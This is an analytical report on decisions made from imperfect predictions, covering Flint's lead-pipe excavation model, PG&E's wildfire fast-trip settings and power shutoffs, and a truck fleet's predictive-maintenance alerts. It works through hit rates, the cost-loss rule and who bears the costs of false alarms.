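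The cost-loss rule shows when a test dig is worth its price. An unneeded full dig cost about $2,500, so a $250 test pays for itself if the chance of finding safe pipes is above 10%. When the model's predicted probability of hazardous pipes is above 90%, it is cheaper on average to replace the pipes without testing first. Abernethy and colleagues calculated that if 77% of homes had hazardous pipes, testing every home first would cost $5,325 per replacement, compared with $5,747 without tests. These figures assume that a test dig always succeeds and never misses lead.

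### Measured accuracy and simulated savings

Abernethy and colleagues tested the model on homes left out of its training data. They report an AUC of nearly 0.92 in their summary and an average of 0.939 in their results. On 1,606 of these homes, the model was right 91.6% of the time. The summary also gives a detection rate of 97%, but the results give a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%. These figures are consistent only if the results swap the last two labels, which would make the false-positive rate 27% and the hit rate about 92%.

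Testing a model on homes next door to those it was trained on can make it look more accurate than it is, because a home's pipes are easy to predict from its neighbours'. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, say that they prevented this by keeping training and test homes in separate neighbourhoods, but the 2018 paper describes a random split. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (Sohail, 2026) describes how Goovaerts, who built a separate Flint model, checked it against 26,750 excavations. The model's AUC was 0.9 for copper and galvanized pipes but only 0.6 for lead, and a change of method raised the lead figure to 0.8.

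To estimate savings, Abernethy and colleagues simulated the 2016–17 programme on about 6,500 homes whose pipe materials were already known. In the actual programme, crews found safe pipes on 18.8% of replacement visits. When the model chose the homes in the simulation, that share fell to 2.0% and the cost of each successful replacement fell from $5,818 to $5,196. This 10.7% reduction would save about $11 million over 18,000 replacements. A second simulation, of a city with 48,000 homes, gave a saving of 11.8%.

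Both simulations ignore the time crews spend travelling between homes. They also compare the model with a programme that was already doing well. City officials had used the researchers' advice mainly to choose where to dig test holes, and the researchers acknowledge that they had less influence on which homes had their pipes replaced. The 10% is therefore an estimate of what the city could have gained by following the model more closely.

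### The year without the model

By the end of 2017, crews had inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of about 70%, according to Alexis Madrigal's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Route Fifty, 2019). Eric Schwartz, who helped build the model, gave a figure of 80% to 82% in Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*. He counted only homes that crews visited intending to replace pipes, while the 70% seems to include homes they were only checking.

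The city then gave the engineering firm AECOM a $5 million contract to run the programme. AECOM did not use the model's predictions. By mid-December 2018, crews had explored 10,531 properties and found pipes to replace at 1,567, or 15%.

The handover had gone badly. AECOM signed its contract in late December 2017, almost three months after it was supposed to start work, and never overlapped with the previous team. Schwartz told a court that the firm's project manager, Alan Wong, had not answered any of the five emails he sent him. Wong said that AECOM had only a map of high-risk areas, while Schwartz said his team had offered a probability for every address. Bridge Michigan quotes an affidavit in which Wong said he knew of no algorithm that could reliably predict buried pipe materials, although an appendix to his statement included a map based on the model.

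The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that was suing the city alongside residents, argued that Flint had abandoned its duty to remove lead quickly. The state said it would suspend payments. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* describes the settlement that followed, which required the city to dig first at up to 5,200 addresses that the model ranked as most likely to have hazardous pipes and to report its progress every month. Webb and colleagues found that the hit rate in 2019 returned almost to its pre-2018 level.

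They also worked out what hit rates mean for costs. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that found safe pipes. Finding N hazardous lines at a hit rate of r takes N/r digs, so the total cost in dollars is

N × 5,000 + N × (1/r − 1) × 3,000.

At a hit rate of 0.80, crews make one unneeded dig for every four replacements, and each replaced pipe costs $5,750. At 0.15, they make almost six unneeded digs for every replacement, and the cost rises to $22,000. Improving the hit rate saves more money when the rate is low. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.25 saves $8,000 per pipe, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 saves about $420.

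The $22,000 figure assumes that every unneeded dig was a full excavation. AECOM had planned to check homes with hydrovac trucks, at $300 or less each, and send replacement crews only where needed. Even at a hit rate of 15%, that would have cost about $7,000 per pipe if the tests had always worked. But in mid-2018 workers found lead in lines that had seemed to be copper when the small hydrovac holes exposed too little of the pipe. Mayor Karen Weaver ordered crews to go back to full digs. Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019) puts the cost of reburying copper pipes at $19.4 million.

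### How much of the fall was due to dropping the model

Nobody assigned homes at random to the model or to AECOM's method, and much else changed in 2018. Weaver wanted digging in every ward, and later at every house on selected blocks. The earlier team had already worked through many of the areas with the most lead, so the remaining lead pipes were harder to find.

The city's final totals give a rough idea of how much the shrinking supply of hazardous pipes mattered. The City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* counts 11,600 lines replaced, 1,380 disconnected and 18,950 found to be copper. Subtracting the work done by the end of 2017 leaves about 23,100 addresses. Between 5,400 and 6,800 of these had hazardous pipes, depending on how many of the disconnected lines were hazardous. Crews picking addresses at random in 2018 would have found hazardous pipes at 23% to 29% of them.

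AECOM's 15% hit rate was worse than random digging, but no model could have kept the rate at 70% over 10,531 digs. Finding every remaining hazardous line would have produced a hit rate of only 51% to 64%. At that rate, the cost formula gives about $6,700 to $7,900 per pipe, compared with $12,300 to $14,900 for random digging. These ranges are better benchmarks for AECOM's $22,000 per pipe than the $5,750 of earlier years, but they are approximate because the totals mix homes with businesses and crews may have visited some addresses twice.

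The precinct results are stronger evidence for the model than the year-to-year drop. Webb and colleagues compared predictions based only on pre-2018 data with what AECOM's crews found. AECOM had ignored the predictions, so its digs tested the model in places where the model's users would rarely have dug.

| Voting precinct | Why it was selected | Digs in 2018 | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate |
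|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Most digs | 417 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 10 | Most digs | 346 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 48 | Most digs | 318 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 22 | Most digs | 267 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 9 | Most digs | 217 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 31 | Highest prediction | 0 | 0.93 | – |
| 27 | Highest prediction | 6 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 40 | Highest prediction | 0 | 0.89 | – |
| 39 | Highest prediction | 10 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 28 | Highest prediction | 58 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

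The model separated good places to dig from bad ones, but its probabilities were inaccurate. In the five precincts with the most digs, it predicted about 300 hazardous lines, and crews found about 130. In the precincts with the highest predictions, it predicted 63 hazardous lines in 74 digs, and crews found about 73. The predictions were too close to the middle in both groups, perhaps because the model pulled precincts with little data towards the city average. For choosing where to dig first, the ranking matters more than the probabilities. A city that wanted to know how many lines it still had to pay to replace would need accurate probabilities too.

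Results for whole wards followed the same pattern. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted that 80% of digs would find lead, crews found it in 156 of 163 digs between January and August 2018. In the Second Ward, they found it at 46 of the 1,220 homes where they dug.

A much simpler signal than the model might have prevented much of this waste. Officials already knew that lead was concentrated in the older centre of the city. In the pilot programme, before the researchers got involved, officials chose homes with high lead readings in the water, pregnant women or small children, and 33 of the 36 homes had hazardous pipes. The fall from 70% to 15% therefore doesn't measure what the model added to local knowledge. Measuring that would require comparing the model with, say, a map of house ages, at a time when the obvious neighbourhoods were running out.

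Webb and colleagues also had an interest in the result, since they were evaluating their own model. They call their comparison strong evidence that data-driven methods are worthwhile. The University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* confirms that the university's researchers founded BlueConduit, a company that helps cities predict where lead lines are. The excavation counts are less open to this doubt because the city had to publish them under the lawsuit.

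The recovery in 2019 can't have lasted through the rest of the programme. From the end of 2018 to July 2026, crews checked roughly 12,600 more addresses and replaced about 3,800 lines, a hit rate of 30%. The model's priority list covered only the likeliest homes, and the city later dug at the others too. Once Flint had decided to check every line, the model could no longer prevent many unneeded digs, but it could still affect how long people with lead pipes had to wait.

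### Residents whose homes were skipped

Weaver said that residents complained, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." Wong thought that people would never accept a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe. Officials had dismissed residents' complaints about the water during the crisis, and the hydrovac mistakes showed that even a physical inspection could miss lead. Algorithm aversion explains little of this distrust, because residents had hardly seen the model at work. They could look up its prediction for their own home only after NRDC published the map in *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*.

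Residents also had good reason to want a dig that a cost-conscious city would postpone, because the public paid for unneeded digs while the household would bear the harm if a lead pipe was missed. Lead can stunt children's development, lower their IQ and raise blood pressure in adults, according to AP's *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026). NRDC's *Legal Battle to Remove Flint's Lead Pipes is Officially Closed* reports that health experts know of no safe level of exposure.

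In precinct 22, where the model gave a 5% chance of hazardous pipes, a dig would cost $3,100 on average, including the occasional replacement. It would pay for itself only if removing a hazardous line was worth more than $62,000. In precinct 31, where the chance was 93%, a removal would need to be worth only about $5,200. A city that puts a very high value on each removal can justify digging in both precincts, but it should still start in precinct 31. In 2018, crews made 267 digs in precinct 22 and none in precinct 31.

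How much harm the delay caused is uncertain. Flint's water has met the federal standard for lead since July 2016, and the 2017 settlement required the state to provide filters. The model's builders wrote in Trellis that service lines might not be the main source of lead in the city's water. If they were right, removing a line would do less good than in the usual account of the crisis. But residents whose pipes contained lead had to rely on filters and water treatment for longer than necessary.

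### Predicted inventories after Flint

Flint removed its last known active lead line on 31 July 2026. Michigan's environment department (EGLE) puts the cost at roughly $140 million (*Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone*, 2026), or about $12,000 per line replaced. The total includes roughly 500 lines discovered beyond those covered by the settlement. The city had finished replacing the settlement lines in July 2025. On the last day, crews also cut off water to a property whose owner had refused an inspection, according to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026).

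Few cities will want to dig at almost every address. A federal rule adopted in 2024 requires most water systems to replace their lead lines within ten years, after three years to prepare. It also gives most of them until the end of 2037 to identify every line of unknown material. A utility association is challenging the rule in court, and the Trump administration has chosen to defend it. NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) gives the hearing date as 30 September 2026.

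The rule lets utilities identify pipes by prediction if the state or other regulator in charge approves. *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026), guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), encourages utilities to use predictive models, including AI, and regulators to accept them. A model can be very simple. For example, a utility might inspect a random sample of its unknown lines and, if none contain lead, ask the regulator to let it classify the rest as non-lead.

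A utility normally has to check such predictions later. It must pool the lines it has classified as non-lead, except those with stronger evidence, such as an installation date after a lead ban. It then inspects a random sample from the pool at two points along each pipe. EPA (2024) sets the sample at 20% for pools of fewer than 1,500 lines and 384 lines for pools of more than 50,000. Most systems must finish by the end of 2034, though a utility that has already done equally strict checks can ask for a waiver.

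If 1% of the lines in a large pool contain lead, a sample of 384 has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% do (50 lines in a pool of 50,000), the chance is about 32%. When a sample turns up lead, the utility has to work with the state to find out whether the method is at fault, and may have to reclassify other lines as unknown.

Misses matter more in these inventories than they did in Flint. A city that uses a model only to decide the order of its digs will eventually reach the lines the model got wrong. But when a utility classifies a line as non-lead, it may never look at the pipe again unless the line falls into the sample.

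Sohail, an independent researcher, examined model-based classifications in New York State, where the public inventory records how each utility identified each line. Of 153 localities that had classified at least 100 addresses with a model, 75 recorded the same material for all of those addresses. That can be correct in a place with no lead, and in 68 of the 75, the utility's inspections either agreed or were too few to tell. In the other seven, inspectors had found lead elsewhere in the locality. East Rochester's model-based entries listed no lead at 472 addresses, but its crews had found lead in 9.69% of the 557 lines they excavated.

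Five of the seven were the boroughs of New York City, where none of the 43,215 model-based entries was listed as lead or unknown. The buildings with these entries are newer than most in the city, which explains about a third of the gap between the model-based entries and the physical inspections. After adjusting for building age, Sohail estimates that roughly 1,150 to 1,450 of the lines contain lead. The audit compares different addresses, so it can't show that any particular entry is wrong. It also doesn't show that a model caused the errors, because the city may have sent crews to the doubtful cases and recorded only the confident predictions as model-based, or its reporting system may have removed the uncertainty.

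New York's guidance typically calls for physical verification of a model's output but accepts some results without it. The median locality in the audit had physically checked 14 lines for every 100 it had classified with a model, and 23 localities had checked none.

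## Power lines: switching off on possible faults to prevent wildfires

A false alarm in Flint cost the city a few thousand dollars for an unneeded dig, but when a California electric utility acts on a false alarm about wildfire, its customers lose power. Electrical equipment ignited nine of the state's 20 most destructive wildfires, and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest utility in the country, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 with $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. PG&E now cuts power to lines in fire-prone areas when dangerous weather is forecast or a sensor reading suggests a fault.

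### Planned shutoffs and fast-trip settings

A planned shutoff, officially a "public safety power shutoff", starts with a forecast. PG&E combines weather, terrain and the dryness of vegetation into a six-level fire index and typically shuts lines off at the highest level. It can warn customers in advance, but everyone on the line loses power whether or not anything would have gone wrong.

Fast-trip settings leave the power on until something seems to touch the line. When a branch falls on a line, the current surges, and protective equipment detects the surge and cuts the power. On dangerous days the utility makes this equipment more sensitive. *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, from the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, reports that the power goes off within a tenth of a second and that the utility cannot give advance notice. Crews must inspect the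 line before they restore power.

San Diego Gas & Electric has used such settings since about 2010, and Southern California Edison since 2018. PG&E tried them on 11,500 miles of line in 2021 and extended them to all its lines in the state's high-fire-threat areas in 2022. It turns them on when its index reaches the third level or higher. In 2022 they were on for about 60% of circuit-days between May and October. A circuit is a branch of the grid that serves a few hundred to a few thousand customers.

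An alarm is false here if the line would not have started a fire. A branch may well have touched the line, but most contacts don't ignite anything. Once the power is cut, nobody can tell whether the line would have started a fire, so researchers have to compare many circuits over many days.

### The estimated fall in ignitions

Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, made this comparison for 767 PG&E circuits. They trained a model on fires from 2015 to 2019, before PG&E's main prevention programmes began, to estimate the daily chance that vegetation touching a circuit would start a fire. They focused on vegetation because it caused 98% of the area burned by fires from PG&E's local lines.

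PG&E had cleared extra vegetation from some circuits but hadn't started with the riskiest, so the researchers could match cleared circuits with uncleared ones at the same estimated risk. They couldn't do this for fast-trip settings because PG&E turned them on everywhere in 2022. Instead, they compared dangerous days before and after the change, using a second model to work out which earlier days PG&E would have turned the settings on.

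Fast-trip settings reduced the chance of an ignition on a high-risk day by 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 90%. Extra clearing reduced it by 48%, with a much wider interval of 3% to 73%. The researchers estimate that without its prevention measures, PG&E would have had 4.5 times as many vegetation ignitions in high-hazard areas in 2022 and 2023. This estimate assumes that planned shutoffs and buried lines prevent every such ignition.

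The estimated 82% reduction depends on which days and circuits are compared. Across all circuits and all days, the estimated reduction was only 32% and could have been zero, though this probably understates the effect because PG&E uses the settings only when fires are likely. Matching each cleared circuit with one other circuit instead of two raised the estimate to 96%. The confidence intervals also don't account for errors in the risk model, and some of the reduction in a before-and-after comparison can come from other improvements made at the same time.

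The utility's own figures are similar. PG&E (2022) claimed 80% fewer ignitions in the 2021 pilot than in the previous three years, and PG&E's *EPSS fact sheet* (2025) gives a 65% reduction for 2024 compared with the 2018 to 2020 average. Both figures are based on past averages and don't single out fires started by vegetation, so the lower figure for 2024 doesn't show that the settings have become less effective.

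### Why an alarm that is almost always false can pay

At its standard threshold, the risk model flagged 79% of the circuit-days that had a fire, but only 0.1% of the circuit-days it flagged had one. Its AUC of 0.93 would be excellent in most fields, but most of its flags were false alarms because vegetation ignites a fire on only about 0.03% of circuit-days. PG&E doesn't use this model to decide when to cut power, but it faces similar odds on an ordinary high-risk day. At those odds, a precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than a thousandth of the loss it would prevent.

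To estimate the cost of switching off power lines, Warner and colleagues value each unit of electricity that customers go without. This comes to $2.40 an hour for an ordinary household, $80 for a household with a medical device, about $48 for a small business and $345 for a larger one. Given the mix of customers who lose power, the average is about $14 per customer-hour (one customer without power for one hour). The study's simulations use somewhat lower values, with a median of about $10.

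Suppose PG&E shuts off a circuit with 1,000 customers for 24 hours. If each hour without power costs a customer $14, the outage costs them about $336,000 in total. With a one in 1,000 chance of a fire, the shutoff is worth it only if the average fire would do more than $336 million of damage. Very few fires do that much, since about 95% of PG&E's ignitions stay below ten acres. Planned shutoffs therefore make sense only on days when a fire is much more likely than one in 1,000, or would spread much further than usual.

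Fast-trip settings cost far less per day than planned shutoffs because the power stays on unless the equipment detects a possible fault. They caused six to seven million customer-hours of outages a year in 2022 and 2023. That is an average of roughly 80 customer-hours, or about $1,100, per circuit for each day the settings were on. Acting on the alarm can therefore be worthwhile at a much lower level of danger than a planned shutoff, even if the alarm is just as unreliable as the forecast behind the shutoff.

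The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of the cost per ignition prevented. The average daily risk implies about 110 vegetation ignitions a year on these circuits without prevention. If four-fifths of them would occur on days when the settings are on, as in the matched sample, the settings prevent about 70 a year. PG&E budgeted about $150 million for the programme in 2022, much of it for inspecting lines after an outage. The table adds the cost of 6.5 million customer-hours of outages, at different values per hour.

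| Value of an hour without power | Total cost per year | Cost per ignition prevented | Average loss per very large fire needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.40 | $166 million | $2.4 million | $0.5 billion |
| $14 | $241 million | $3.4 million | $0.7 billion |
| $50 | $475 million | $6.8 million | $1.4 billion |
| $100 | $800 million | $11.4 million | $2.3 billion |

The last column is based on the assumptions that only fires of at least 10,000 acres do any damage and that one ignition in 200 grows that large, which is PG&E's average. On dangerous days, a larger share of ignitions presumably grows that large, which would lower the break-even point.

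Losses of this size do happen. PG&E's table of fires lists the Dixie Fire of 2021, which burned 963,309 acres and destroyed or damaged 1,405 structures. At $500,000 per structure, the building losses alone come to $0.7 billion. But the same table lists the Mosquito Fire of 2022, which burned 76,788 acres and destroyed or damaged 78 structures. The average loss depends on a handful of fires, too few to estimate it precisely. The Camp Fire of 2018 alone accounts for two-thirds of the structures lost to fires started by PG&E's equipment during the study period. It also started on a high-voltage transmission line, while the study covers fast-trip settings on local distribution lines.

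### Clearing trees and burying lines

Warner and colleagues compared ways of preventing these fires by cost per building saved, including the cost of outages, and found that fast-trip settings were the cheapest. Combining them with planned shutoffs was also cheaper, on average, than burying lines, which was cheaper than clearing vegetation. Burying a line costs about $3 million a mile and lasts around 40 years. Clearing all vegetation within 12 feet of a line costs about $250,000 a mile, and the plants grow back.

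The ranking leaves out deaths, smoke and damage to ecosystems. It also leaves out PG&E's planned shutoffs of 2019, which caused more than 100 million customer-hours of outages. The study assumes about 12 million a year for the later, more selective programme, so its favourable result for shutoffs applies only to that programme.

PG&E intends to replace about 8,000 miles of overhead line with 10,000 miles of buried line, which is longer because it has to go around obstacles. Warner and colleagues estimate that fast-trip settings and planned shutoffs could achieve the same reduction in risk with little or no burying, and save about $30 billion after paying for the outages. Once the settings are in place, burying a mile of line prevents fewer fires, so it costs about four times as much per building saved.

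The $30 billion saving would disappear if each customer-hour without power were valued at about $75 instead of about $10. Spread over 40 years at the study's discount rate of 2.5%, the saving is about $1.2 billion a year, and the two programmes together cause some 18 million customer-hours of outages a year. If a hotter climate increased the outages by half, a value of about $50 would be enough to cancel the saving. Warner and colleagues varied their values by only a third in either direction, so they did not test their ranking at values this high.

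Fast-trip settings also leave about 18% of the ignition risk. In Daily Energy Insider's *Experts cite increasing necessity of undergrounding power lines*, PG&E's chief executive, Patricia Poppe, defends burying lines by saying it removes 98% of the risk, compared with 65% for insulated overhead lines. A report from UC Berkeley Goldman School recommends a mixture, with PG&E burying at least 600 miles a year by 2029. Priority would go to places where a fire would do the most harm and where the settings work less well because of high winds or trees that could fall on the lines.

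### Who bears the cost

The people who lose power and the people who would lose their homes are often neighbours, but they aren't always the same people, and neither group sets the threshold. PG&E counts two million customers in the areas where it uses fast-trip settings. Outages there in 2022 and 2023 averaged just over three hours a year per customer, but the time varied widely because circuits that run through forest trip more often than others.

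Customers who rely on electricity for a medical device bear about 5% of the outage hours, or more than 300,000 hours a year. The study's figure of $80 an hour for these customers is a guess at an average. It may be too high for someone with a spare battery, and it is far too low for someone whose breathing machine stops. Valuing these customers' hours at ten times as much would raise the average for all customers from $14 to about $50 an hour, which is near the point where burying lines starts to be competitive. PG&E offers free and reduced-cost backup power, which lowers the harm from every false alarm and might be a cheaper remedy for the most vulnerable customers than a less sensitive setting.

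Medical customers also suffer more from an outage they didn't expect. A planned shutoff should give them time to charge a battery or leave, but only if the warning arrives. California Legislature's *SB 292* (2025), an analysis of a bill on power outages, cites a finding by the Public Advocates Office, a consumer watchdog, that Southern California Edison failed to send 307,211 required notifications during the fires of 2025. The CPUC raised its concerns in a letter that October. Southern California Edison's *2026 PSPS Action Plan* (2026), written in response, includes measures to improve notifications, though these can't help with fast-trip outages, which come without warning.

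Rural counties have complained that utilities' reports make it hard to see how many outages fast-trip settings cause for their residents. RCRC, which represents these counties, reports that the CPUC has agreed to several of its requests. Large utilities will have to report fast-trip outages and planned shutoffs separately, and explain how changes to the settings may have affected the number of outages. SB 292 would require the CPUC to decide by January 2027 whether to look at reliability by census tract, an area much smaller than a county.

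Other critics doubt that a utility has any reason to weigh these costs properly. The Manhattan Institute's *Playing with Fire* calls planned shutoffs low-cost insurance, because the utility reduces its liability for fires and loses only the revenue from unsold electricity. It adds that PG&E never provided a cost-benefit analysis for its shutoffs since autumn 2019. It also argues that the Camp Fire was an outlier and should not set the standard for every windy day.

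The argument about incentives is convincing, because a company that pays for misses and not for false alarms will set its threshold too low, even if its forecasts are good. The argument about outliers is weaker. Rare disasters make up most of the expected loss, so leaving them out would make almost any precaution look wasteful, though it is hard to estimate how often they happen.

Utilities have a different incentive for burying lines, because regulators let them earn a return on capital investments through customers' bills. They earn no return on the cost of inspecting lines after a fast-trip outage. The Japan Times' *California's crushing power bills* (2024) reports that PG&E's programme of burying lines contributed to an increase of about $380, or 16.5%, in average bills that year. Because all customers share that cost, including those in cities who face little risk of fire or fast-trip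 outages, someone in a rural area may reasonably prefer a buried line even if it costs the public more than the outages it prevents.

Synapse Energy's *PG&E's Undergrounding Program Benefits Shareholders More Than It Reduces Wildfire Risk* argues that PG&E has also buried many of the wrong lines. Under one of PG&E's own risk models, the company had buried 75 miles in the riskiest tenth of its network when it could have buried 681. Under a newer model, 35% of 192 buried miles were in the riskiest tenth. The consultancy still wants PG&E to bury lines where the risk justifies the cost.

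### Changes to the settings

PG&E has tried to reduce the harm from fast-trip outages without making the equipment less sensitive, since that sensitivity prevents fires. It clears vegetation where branches are likely to fall on a line, so that the equipment trips less often. It has improved communication between protective devices so that a fault cuts off fewer customers, and it keeps dedicated crews ready to restore power. It can also send helicopters and drones to inspect lines more quickly.

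Some later changes make the system more sensitive. In 2023 PG&E added a way to detect lines that have fallen to the ground, and CPUC's *ISM status update report 6* (2025) also lists a method that detects a partial loss of voltage. These additions can catch faults that the original settings miss, but each one could also cause more false alarms.

Better sensors may reduce both fires and outages. Gridware's *Quantifying the Economic Value of Active Grid Response in High Fire-Risk Areas* reports that, when fast-trip settings were on, circuits with the company's sensors had 48% fewer ignitions than with the settings alone. The average outage per customer was also a median of 16% shorter, and 24% shorter on circuits with frequent outages. Gridware sells the sensors, so an independent check would be useful. Shorter outages make every alarm, true or false, less disruptive without requiring the utility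 to accept more fires.

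## Truck fleets: breakdown alerts for repair technicians

An alert about a truck engine has no effect unless a technician acts on it, whereas PG&E's protective equipment cuts the power automatically. A trucking company can service its vehicles on a fixed schedule and fix them when they break down. With predictive maintenance, it also repairs parts that its data suggest will soon fail. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied a large, unnamed American company that makes and distributes consumer goods. The company bought an alert tool for predictive maintenance in March 2020. They call the tool PredictFix.

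Harris and Yellen estimate that the tool saved $240 to $480 per truck per year, or 85% of what better repair decisions could have saved. But repair and breakdown rates did not change significantly after the tool arrived, so the estimate depends on a model of how technicians decide.

### The choice between repairing and waiting

The company employs several hundred technicians, who typically look after 30 to 60 trucks each. In the model, a technician decides every week whether to repair a truck's engine or leave it alone. A repair requires parts and labour, takes the truck off the road and uses workshop space. Waiting risks a breakdown, which may require a tow and a replacement truck, and can upset the driver and the shops expecting a delivery. Harris and Yellen estimate from conversations with the company that a breakdown costs $5,000 to $10,000 in total.

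Under the cost-loss rule, if a breakdown costs $5,000, a $500 repair is worthwhile when the chance of a breakdown is above 10%. Harris and Yellen estimate that the average ratio of repair cost to breakdown cost was 0.091 before the tool and 0.115 afterwards. Engines break down in only about 1.5% of truck-weeks (one truck for one week), so it is usually cheaper to wait. Technicians made repairs in 10.5% of truck-weeks, not counting scheduled maintenance, because some trucks are much riskier than average and some repairs are cheap.

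Unlike a raisin grower deciding whether to cover the crop tonight, a technician faces the same truck again next week, so a repair now also lowers the risk in later weeks. Harris and Yellen model this by assuming that a repair resets the engine's condition. If parts might be unavailable next month, it can make sense to repair an engine now even though its risk of breakdown would normally be acceptable.

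### Alerts made from data the technicians already had

A heavy truck produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and 10 fault codes on a typical day, so someone responsible for 30 to 60 trucks receives at least 120,000 measurements and 300 to 600 fault codes. The truck's computer issues a fault code when a measurement breaks one of several thousand factory-set rules, and technicians report that a very large share of the codes are false alarms.

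PredictFix uses the same measurements and codes to issue an alert when a component seems likely to fail. The company's managers labelled each type of alert as high severity, such as engine overheating, or medium severity, such as a coolant leak. The study's data include 8.3 million fault codes but fewer than 3,000 alerts.

PredictFix would be worthless to an ideal user because, by Blackwell's theorem, a signal computed entirely from information that someone already has can't improve that person's decisions. It can save money only because real technicians don't have time to read all the data or don't know how to interpret it.

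High-severity alerts came before 21.4% of breakdowns and appeared in 2.3% of truck-weeks without a breakdown. At a base rate of 1.5%, these figures imply a hit rate of about 12%, only slightly above the average cost ratio. The true rate is probably higher, because an alert counts as false when the repair it prompted prevents a breakdown. Even so, a high-severity alert may justify a cheap repair but not an expensive one. The tool doesn't account for costs, so technicians have to weigh them.

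Harris and Yellen also trained their own model on the truck data to find out how predictable breakdowns were. It had an AUC of 0.778. High-severity alerts were nearly as accurate as this model at the same false-alarm rate, but medium-severity alerts were much less accurate than they could have been.

### How technicians responded

Good predictions don't always help professionals. Harris and Yellen cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average and two studies of judges that found no evidence of better outcomes from risk scores.

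Technicians might have repaired many of the same trucks without alerts, so comparing weeks with and without alerts would exaggerate the tool's effect. To account for this, Harris and Yellen trained another model to reproduce the alerts and applied it to data from before the tool arrived. In weeks when PredictFix would have issued a high-severity alert, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make a repair than in the week before. Once technicians could see the alerts, the increase was 26.3 points. The estimated effect of a high-severity alert is therefore 18 points, compared with 5.2 points for a medium-severity alert.

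An effect of 18 points is large compared with the weekly average of 10.5%, but technicians repaired only 36.6% of trucks in the week of a high-severity alert. They may have had good reasons to wait, such as a full workshop, or they may have missed or doubted the alert. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. We can't tell from the repair rate alone whether the technicians made the same mistake.

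### The before-and-after comparison

Harris and Yellen compared the six months before the tool arrived with a 20-month period starting a year after it arrived. Technicians made repairs in 10.8% of truck-weeks in the first period and 10.5% in the second. Breakdowns rose from 1.4% to 1.7% of truck-weeks. Neither change was statistically significant.

The pandemic began between the two periods. The average cost of parts and labour for a repair rose by $128, or about a fifth, and workshops had about 12% more open jobs per truck. When repairs become more expensive, technicians have reason to do fewer and accept more breakdowns. Any resulting rise in breakdowns could have hidden a benefit from the tool.

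The comparison was also too imprecise to detect the estimated saving. High-severity alerts appeared in about 2.6% of truck-weeks, so an 18-percentage-point increase in repairs after these alerts would raise the overall repair rate by less than half a point, which is about the standard error of the comparison. If each breakdown costs $5,000, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on breakdowns runs from a saving of about $260 per truck per year to an extra cost of about $1,840. The data are therefore consistent with the estimated saving of $240, but also with a loss.

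### Separating beliefs from costs

The records don't show why a technician didn't repair a truck. The technician may have thought the engine was safe, or expected a breakdown but had no spare parts. Harris and Yellen distinguish between these explanations by looking at what makes repairs more or less common.

The number of jobs waiting in a workshop affects the cost of a repair but doesn't help a technician predict whether a particular engine will fail. Any drop in repairs when the workshop is busy therefore shows how strongly technicians respond to costs. A fault code gives information about the engine but not the workshop, so an increase in repairs after a certain code shows how much it worries technicians. Because some codes also point to expensive repairs, Harris and Yellen use the maintenance records to estimate how each truck's condition affects the cost of parts and labour.

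These responses reveal how technicians ranked trucks by risk in each period. To turn the rankings into probabilities, Harris and Yellen assume that technicians are right about the average risk and see no risk in some trucks. They then check whether the trucks that technicians seemed to consider risky were the ones that broke down.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
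| AUC of technicians' implied predictions | 0.598 | 0.704 | 0.779 |
| Truck-weeks with a wrong decision (simulated) | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Yearly cost per truck above the benchmark (simulated) | $283 | $43 | $0 |

The benchmark is a technician who knows each truck's risk as estimated by Harris and Yellen's own prediction model. The improvement in AUC supports their method. They estimated technicians' beliefs from repair decisions and used the breakdown data only to set the average, so if the method had picked up only noise, the implied predictions would have been no better than guessing.

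### The estimated saving

To value the improvement in dollars, Harris and Yellen simulated 500,000 truck-years for each column of the table. They held repair costs at their first-period level throughout, so that only the technicians' beliefs differed. With the tool, total costs fell by $240 per truck per year if a breakdown costs $5,000, and by $480 if it costs $10,000. Results were similar with second-period repair costs.

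A fleet of 700 trucks, about the number in the study, would save between $168,000 and $336,000 a year before paying for the tool.

The tool closed 59% of the gap in AUC but 85% of the gap in cost. The AUC doesn't account for the cost of errors, and most of the remaining wrong decisions cost little because the repair cost about as much as the breakdown costs it was expected to save.

### What the absence of an alert is worth

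All of the simulated saving came from lower repair costs. With each breakdown assumed to cost $5,000, repair costs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60, or one extra breakdown a year for about every 80 trucks. The managers had bought the tool to identify trucks about to fail, and if they had judged it by the number of breakdowns, they might have concluded that it was slightly harmful.

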